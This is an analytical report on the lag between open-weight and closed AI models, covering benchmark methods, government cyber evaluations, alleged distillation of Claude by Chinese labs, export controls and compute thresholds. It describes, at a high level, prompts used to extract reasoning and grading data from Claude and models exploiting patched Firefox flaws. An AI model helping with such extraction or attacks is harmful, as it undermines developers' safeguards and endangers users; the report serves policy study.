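Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot. On Epoch's scores, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

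In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months so far that year. This is weak evidence that the gap had grown, because the earlier estimate covered almost three years, the new one covered only five months, and Epoch had changed its calculation. For each day in 2026, it now took the best open model available and counted back to the last day when the best closed model was not significantly better.

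That word "significantly" makes the lag a good deal shorter. Epoch recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably somewhat worse can pass this test. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Epoch also measured the gap in points without this allowance, and the average was 8. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

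Small differences in score can change the estimated lag as much as the choice of method does. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That is slightly above GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out 8.4 months earlier, in August 2025, and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months earlier, in November. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes both models' scores.

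Other indexes give shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. In September 2026 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* noted that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer had called the report partly advocacy. Mozilla's estimate is still close to Epoch's.

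The indexes disagree even more about the past. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek-V3 lagged by 9.8 months, the longest of any leading open model, because it only matched Claude 3 Opus. On Epoch's 2025 scores, V3 matched a three-month-old version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Estimates from unfamiliar tests

Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident, much more easily than for a private one whose questions they have never seen. In 2026, researchers made about 110 measurements of the lag between open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. The two groups have no tests in common, so the shared trend is probably real.

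Two of the private tests were not completely private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, and ARC-AGI's makers had sent questions through closed-model companies' servers to test their models. Any advantage from this went to closed models, so these two tests may overstate the gap.

The US government's tests also show a long lag. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones. In November it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but still trailed them. By the following spring it had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

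CAISI borrows a method from school testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI publishes, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The scores behind these totals are uneven:

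| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97 | 92–95 | 96–100 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
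| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, and most of its lag comes from the tests in the last three rows. This may be partly because V4 Pro had seen questions from the other tests, since two of these three are at least partly private. That explanation is weaker for the hacking challenges, which come from a public website. V4 Pro may simply be worse at long practical tasks.

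DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models about two months old at the time. DeepSeek and CAISI could both have reported their results accurately, because they mostly chose different tests. CAISI settled its list before seeing any results, so it did not pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. Its weighting still affects the answer, because abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the total and only one of the nine tests, ARC-AGI-2, measured it. CAISI also has an interest in the result, as DeepSeek does, because it belongs to an agency that works to advance American leadership in AI.

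In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The drop in the lag from eight months to six may partly reflect different tests, since CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2 and added a benchmark on attacking a web browser's software. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored 42%, well below the older Opus 4.6 and about the same as V4 Pro.

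For these two models, the choice of test changes the lag by a factor of two or more:

| Open model | Basis of comparison | Similar closed model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all tests | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
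| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argued that no single set of tests can cover the whole period, because developers improve on a benchmark until nearly every new model does well on it and it is no longer useful for comparing them. The researchers therefore split the history into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and chose about four popular tests for each. They then measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era.

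R1 fell 12 points short of o1-preview on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers concluded that the time to catch up had halved with each era.

Three eras are not much evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which model marks the start of each. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the tests used for the agent era, and open models took six months to match it. The result differs from the 17-benchmark comparison mostly because of how each dates the point when open models caught up with o1-preview. The lag has grown since then if R1 caught up in four months, but it has shrunk if open models needed 8.5 months. Both answers are reasonable, because R1 had caught up in contest mathematics but was still behind in much else.

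### Other reasons for the disagreement

Preparation for tests is probably the main reason public benchmarks give shorter lags. Questions from a public test can end up in the training data, and developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Such practice is legitimate, but it raises the score more than the general ability. Epoch AI gave this as one reason its estimate of four months may be too low. Closed developers also prepare for tests, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researcher Nathan Lambert judged in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that Chinese companies focus only slightly more on benchmark scores than their American rivals. He was surprised that the closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their developers have.

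Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to everyday work. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily tasks even though Kimi K3 beat it on the combined score they used, partly because Anthropic had built better software around Fable. The largest companies with closed models learn from many paying customers, which probably helps them more with real tasks than with tests. If so, the practical gap is longer than the gap on benchmarks, though nobody has measured it well.

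Faulty hosting pushes the estimates the other way, making the lag look too long. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to the developer's own servers, so they often use an outside company that hosts the open model. If that company sets the model up badly, the model scores lower than it should. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on cloud processors it controlled, and it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. It still found a lag of eight months, so bad hosting is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Smaller choices, such as the prompt, also affect scores. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

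Most estimates of the lag count from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had it for months by then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in-house 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Open developers also hold models back for testing, but usually don't say for how long. So the lag between what the leading companies have and what anyone can download is probably longer than the published figures, by an unknown amount.

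The shorter estimates are fair for the kinds of problems developers know well. For unfamiliar and practical work, the evidence favors a lag of roughly six to ten months in the first half of 2026.

### The lag in hacking

A model's average ability is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous, so several groups have measured hacking separately. AISI used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated computer networks, which test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on one network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the networks than on the short tasks, though AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. AISI had earlier measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

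In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the strongest models gained full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. Artificial Analysis had ranked K3 third in overall intelligence, which suggests that a model can rank high on a general index and still be far behind in dangerous skills.

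But K3 finished the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had finished it before. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks without human help, if someone told it to and gave it access. The simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path to the goal, so a real network would be harder to attack. Although K3 was far behind the best models, it had reached a level of ability the institutes thought worth reporting.

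The next leading open model was GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked it first among open models in October 2026, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Open models also make a given level of hacking ability cheaper. AISI calculated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost 28 cents.

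### Is a trailing model a frontier model?

If "frontier" means the most advanced models of the day, a short lag is enough to exclude a model. None of these estimates puts an open model clearly ahead of the best closed models, so the White House commitments of July 2023, as worded, would exclude every open model. The UK's slightly wider wording would have included Llama 3.1 405B for about seven weeks, because the model matched the best closed model on Epoch's scores from its release until o1-mini came out.

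A regulator could use a broader relative definition that includes models trailing by up to, say, six months, but someone would then have to choose the test used to measure the lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro would be a frontier model according to the Artificial Analysis index but not according to CAISI. Companies would have a reason to argue for whichever index gave them the classification they preferred, and a developer that wanted to avoid the rules could prepare less for the chosen tests.

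A government that wants to learn what is coming has good reason to watch closed models most closely, because new abilities usually appear in them first. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert described open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On this view, an open model that trails by six months gives officials little information that they could not already have got from closed models.

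An ability can still do harm after people know about it. Two weeks after Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, it published a second finding about the same model, summarized in *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch's research on the subject. For six releases of Firefox, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A closed model could have done the same in the spring, but that does not protect a user who has not yet received a fix.

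The absolute reading fits the category's original purpose better. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for models that could seriously endanger the public, and a model does not become less capable when a competitor releases a stronger one. Open release can even make an old level of ability more dangerous. When an open model reaches a level that only closed models had before, people can use that ability without a developer's controls for the first time.

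However, some of the original wording does not fit models that trail the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues gave cyberattacks of "unprecedented" power as one example, but a trailing model's attacks will usually have a precedent.

The Firefox result does not prove that GLM-5.3 poses a severe risk to public safety. It concerns flaws that Mozilla had already found and fixed, which are easier to exploit than unknown ones, and skilled people could already write such attacks. The added risk comes from attacks requiring less money and skill. That risk could be considerable, since many more people have $1,000 than have the expertise, but Epoch tested the model's ability and did not measure harm to the public. A regulator who judged models by their absolute ability would still have to decide what level is too high.

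That level may also change as defenses improve. If Mozilla delivered its fixes faster, attackers would have less time to use GLM-5.3 in this way. In the meantime, defenders can use the stronger closed models or the open ones. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. He argued that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

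Papadatos's argument is stronger for organizations that are slow to update, which are also the most exposed to attacks like the Firefox ones. Delangue's applies better to large technology companies, which can start using a new model almost as quickly as an attacker can. Model capabilities that these companies can defend against may therefore remain dangerous to a hospital for years.

During those years the models also get easier to run. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, an ability that first appears in a closed model will be available to anyone with a rack of expensive processors after several months, and to many people with a good home computer soon after. An absolute definition would have to cover all of these models, including small ones from developers that no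 government had in mind in 2023.

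## Did Chinese labs need American models and chips to keep pace?

If Chinese developers stay close behind by training on the outputs of American models, the frontier is still a few companies whose decisions set the pace for everyone. A pause at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would then slow the open models too, some months later. If Chinese developers can reach the same level alone, a pause would let them take the lead. If Chinese companies can't train leading models without Nvidia's processors, the US government also has some influence over developers that its laws don't otherwise reach.

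### Distillation with and without the teacher's weights

Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The large model, called the teacher, gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The small model, the student, does the same, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 95% and Sydney 3%. The student then learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Lima.

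A company that distills a competitor's closed model usually gets only the text the model writes. It sees the word "Canberra" but not the 95% probability the teacher gave it, so the formula reduces to −log p_student(the token the teacher wrote). The student learns less from each token and needs more of them. The competitor may also hide its model's raw reasoning. A student can still learn a great deal from text alone, which is all DeepSeek used to make its small distilled versions of R1.

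Large models can also be trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, but a model as large as Kimi K3 needs its own pre-training on trillions of tokens before those answers are much use. Distillation from a competitor mostly helps afterward, in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that DeepSeek allegedly gave Claude. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training examples even when the real reasoning is hidden. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, so that its grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained on these grades could in principle become better than Claude, because it isn't copying Claude's answers and judging an answer is often easier than writing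 one.

### The allegations

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways to disguise it, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese startup. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses and other account data, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved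 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The US government took up the complaint in April. White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments.

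The claimed volumes then grew quickly. In a June letter to lawmakers, described in Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign so far. By September, Anthropic counted seven Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table combines Anthropic's February and June figures with the September figures collected in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The daily averages are calculated from the periods given.

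| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before late February 2026 | unknown |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | before late February 2026 | unknown |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before late February 2026 | unknown |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | 640,000 |
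| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so their totals can't be added together. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to a Reuters story carried by WDEZ.

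Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation on September 8. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another startup, StepFun. It called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

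China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. In 2025, when Nature reviewed its R1 paper, DeepSeek had said that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but conceded that V3's training data came from the web and included answers those models had written.

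### How good is the evidence?

In the advisory, the agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after R1. GPT-5, for example, appeared more than six months later. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but they date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out. Most of the models on the list as printed came too late to help train the original R1, which shocked investors in January 2025. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of distilling gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

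They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve R1. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek relied on an American model, because external data can come from many other sources.

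Anthropic's account is more detailed, but outsiders can't inspect its logs. The company competes with the labs it accuses and has long supported export controls, and it argues that distillation explains progress that might otherwise suggest the controls had failed. Still, OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints, and there is independent evidence that the resale market exists. According to Uren's summary of a profile by Zilan Qian in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese professors, students and programmers buy access to Claude through intermediaries, sometimes at 70–90% below the official price. The intermediaries can afford this partly because they sell customers' conversations to companies that train models. A developer could therefore get a large collection of Claude's answers without opening an account. Some of the suspicious traffic probably also comes from people who just want to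 use Claude, and Anthropic says that resellers mix this traffic with distillation requests.

Several Chinese companies likely collected American models' outputs on a large scale. It is far less clear how much this improved their own models, and EconoTimes noted that the disclosures don't measure the improvement.

As a rough estimate, if an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the text on which it pre-trained V3. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 2% of that amount. Coding sessions can be many times longer, so Alibaba's total could be considerable, but DeepSeek's would still be trivial. Fine-tuning, however, needs much less data than pre-training. R1's main fine-tuning round used about 800,000 examples, so even 150,000 good answers could have made a difference to a later model.

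The case that Chinese labs depended on American models is weakest for R1's reasoning. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, and R1-Zero improved through rewards for correct answers, without examples to imitate. Anthropic says the campaigns mainly targeted coding, tool use and long agent tasks, where a program can't always check each step and a strong teacher model is more useful. A commentary in Just Security concluded that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. That is probably true, but distillation could have contributed a little or a lot.

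Kimi K3 is the clearest example of this uncertainty. Quartz (2026) reported that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to distill Claude Fable 5 that could switch between access routes to avoid detection. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before K3's launch, and for part of that time no one could use it because of US export controls. Moonshot could hardly have pre-trained K3 in the remaining time, so any data from Fable must have gone into the final stages of training. Those stages can make a model much more useful, but the pre-trained model still had to be built without Fable's data.

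Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%, mainly by restricting access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Uren had predicted in July that the resale market would adapt to anything short of a complete ban because it was so lucrative.

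### Which chips did they use?

The evidence that Chinese labs depended on American chips is firmer, partly because it comes from the developers. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800s, using 512 of them for R1, and ran early experiments on older A100s. The United States allowed H800 sales to China until October 2023, so if DeepSeek's account is accurate, it could have legally bought the chips it used to train its most famous models. Outside estimates of its total chip stock varied widely, and some included H100s, which the United States had barred from China in 2022, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

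American officials say later models relied on banned chips. In February 2026 a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell processors, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, and would probably remove the technical traces of their use. The official wouldn't explain how the government knew, and Nvidia declined to comment, Deccan Herald reported. DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, in April.

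Kratsios made a similar accusation against Moonshot in July, alongside the one about Fable. He said the company had acquired servers with Blackwell-generation GB300s and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. Kratsios's wording leaves open whether the chips trained K3. It also combines acquiring servers with using chips abroad, which the law treated differently. Export controls covered the sale of the servers, but a Chinese company could often rent the same processors in another country without violating those controls.

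The Commerce Department tried to close that gap on November 16, 2026, with a rule that took effect immediately. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that data centers abroad serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify the end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing, because the department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The rule applies an idea similar to Toner and Fist's from 2023 to the places where Chinese companies rent computing power.

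Developers have also trained large models on Chinese chips, the obvious alternative to American ones. In May 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend processors, and said the model performed about as well as R1. But Huawei had a strong incentive to make its own chips work, and other companies have found them harder to use. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia chips for training after repeated failures.

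Supply is also a problem. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and has to use older ones in more steps, which produces more defective chips. Rhodium Group cited a report that the usable share of Huawei's Ascend chips had risen from 20% to 40% in a year, which still left most of them unusable. The chips also needed South Korean high-speed memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024, after Huawei had had months to stockpile it.

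### What did R1 show about export controls?

Critics saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed. American policy assumed that a leading model needed enormous numbers of the best chips, and DeepSeek had matched o1 in mathematics without them. It also sold access at about 4% of OpenAI's price. The shortage may have helped DeepSeek by giving its engineers a reason to work on 8-bit training and faster communication between chips. DW later described a similar effect across the Chinese industry, where companies short of high-end chips turned to open models built on "good enough" technology.

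Supporters of the controls thought R1 strengthened their case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) pointed out that the H800 had been legal until October 2023 and that chips remain useful for years, so the controls had barely begun to take effect. It also argued that efficiency makes chips more valuable, much as oil reserves would be worth more if cars went ten times as far on the same fuel. An American company can adopt DeepSeek's published methods and run them on far more processors. Liang had said that chip bans, not money, were a problem for DeepSeek. Rhodium Group agreed that better algorithms complement computing power rather than replace it.

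Both sides are partly right, because matching a leading model takes less computation than building it first. The foundation estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a company eight months behind needs a third to two thirds of the computation the leader used. DeepSeek's V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and took about a tenth of the computation, a much larger saving than the estimate implies, although Llama's dense design made it easy to beat on efficiency. A follower can stay close this way for a long time, but it is much harder to overtake a company that knows the same methods and has more chips.

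R1 was good evidence against the idea that export controls would keep Chinese companies from building near-frontier models, but it was little help in judging whether they could lead. Supporters of the controls had also predicted that the gap would widen as Chinese chip stockpiles aged and Blackwell chips filled American data centers. That has not clearly happened. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index.

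Supporters of the controls can reply that Moonshot had help from Fable and from Blackwell chips in Thailand. They may be right, but if a company could get around the controls by using chips in Thailand, the controls hadn't limited its computing power very much. Their position also becomes hard to test if they take a Chinese model falling behind as evidence that the controls work, and one keeping up as evidence that its developer cheated. The allegation is a problem for critics of the controls too, because Moonshot would have had little reason to go to such trouble for advanced chips if they no longer mattered much.

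### What would settle it?

An open model that clearly passed every closed one in some field would be evidence of independence, since there would be no better teacher to copy. The lead would have to hold up on private tests and in practical work, not just in benchmark scores. Kimi K3 outscored its alleged teacher, Fable 5, but Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable. A student model can also surpass its teachers by learning from several with different strengths, or by using one as a grader and improving from there.

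Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which are not open to the public, offer another test of whether Chinese labs need American models. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against either. If a Chinese model gained one of their abilities before any publicly available model had it, its developers could not have got that ability from an American model's answers unless the access controls had failed.

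American companies could also look for direct traces of distillation. The three security agencies advised them to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. If the alterations followed a secret pattern, a company could later check whether an open model reproduced it, and outsiders could repeat the check because they have the weights. The check would show whether the data had gone into training, but not how much it had helped. Ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

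The most useful evidence may come from the restrictions of autumn 2026. K3.1 Pro appeared only 11 days after Anthropic announced its safeguards, too soon to show much about their effect. Later models will be more informative, although developers can still use stored transcripts or turn to other American models. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was losing Claude's reasoning or losing rented chips, because the two losses came about a month apart. If several generations of models keep the same lag while both restrictions hold, the argument that Chinese developers needed Claude's reasoning or rented chips will be much weaker.

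## Can a training-compute threshold still find the developers that matter?

Governments adopted training-compute thresholds within months of the first proposals. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, agreed that December, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California used the order's 10^26 figure later that year in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A developer that crosses one of these thresholds takes on extra duties, such as publishing how it manages risks.

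SB 53 also requires state officials to review its definitions every year, and the criteria for that review show why compute appealed to lawmakers. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, officials should consider whether developers can tell before training that the rules will apply to them, how complicated this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

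Regulators also expected the cost of compute to narrow the list to a few rich companies. At DeepSeek-V3's training speed and DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $16 million, which many more companies can afford. Finally, training compute tracked a model's ability fairly well as long as developers used similar methods.

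### Estimating a model's compute

Outsiders can estimate the compute for pre-training with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, the model multiplies a number by each active parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 operations per parameter. Training then works backward through the same parameters, calculating how the error arose and how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more operations per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, the inactive parameters aren't used for that token, so they don't count.

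| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |

For Llama, the rule gives the same figure that Meta published. For V3, the estimate can be roughly checked against chip time. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip hours of pre-training, so the estimate implies that each chip performed about 340 trillion operations per second. That is about a third of an H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its rated speed with 8-bit numbers, which is plausible for a large training run.

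Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip hours. Even if the chips had run at the same rate throughout, R1's total would be only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, was therefore far below both thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and clearly weaker model, was well above the European one.

DeepSeek's hardware would also have fallen below the separate threshold that Biden's order set for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 could theoretically perform about 2 × 10^18 with 16-bit numbers or 4 × 10^18 with 8-bit numbers, at most 4% of the threshold.

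The same rule helps bound the training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. Its pre-training would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 34 trillion tokens, a little over twice as many as V3's, and the American threshold of 10^26 after 340 trillion. V4-Pro could therefore be on either side of the European threshold, but it is very unlikely to have crossed the American one unless DeepSeek used far more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

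Estimates like these are easier to make for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, although they still depend on the developer for the number of training tokens. The companies with the best closed models usually keep both figures secret.

### How better methods erode a fixed threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train could be matched a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Older estimates put the improvement at a slower rate. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months. The UK government's 2023 figure was a doubling every year.

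The choice of rate makes a large difference. The table shows the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the time until that amount falls below the European threshold.

| Rate of improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Falls below 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold every 16 months (Reason Foundation) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
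| Twofold a year (UK government) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

A legislature could keep up with the slowest of these rates by updating the threshold every few years, but at the fastest rate, the threshold could be badly out of date before the law took effect.

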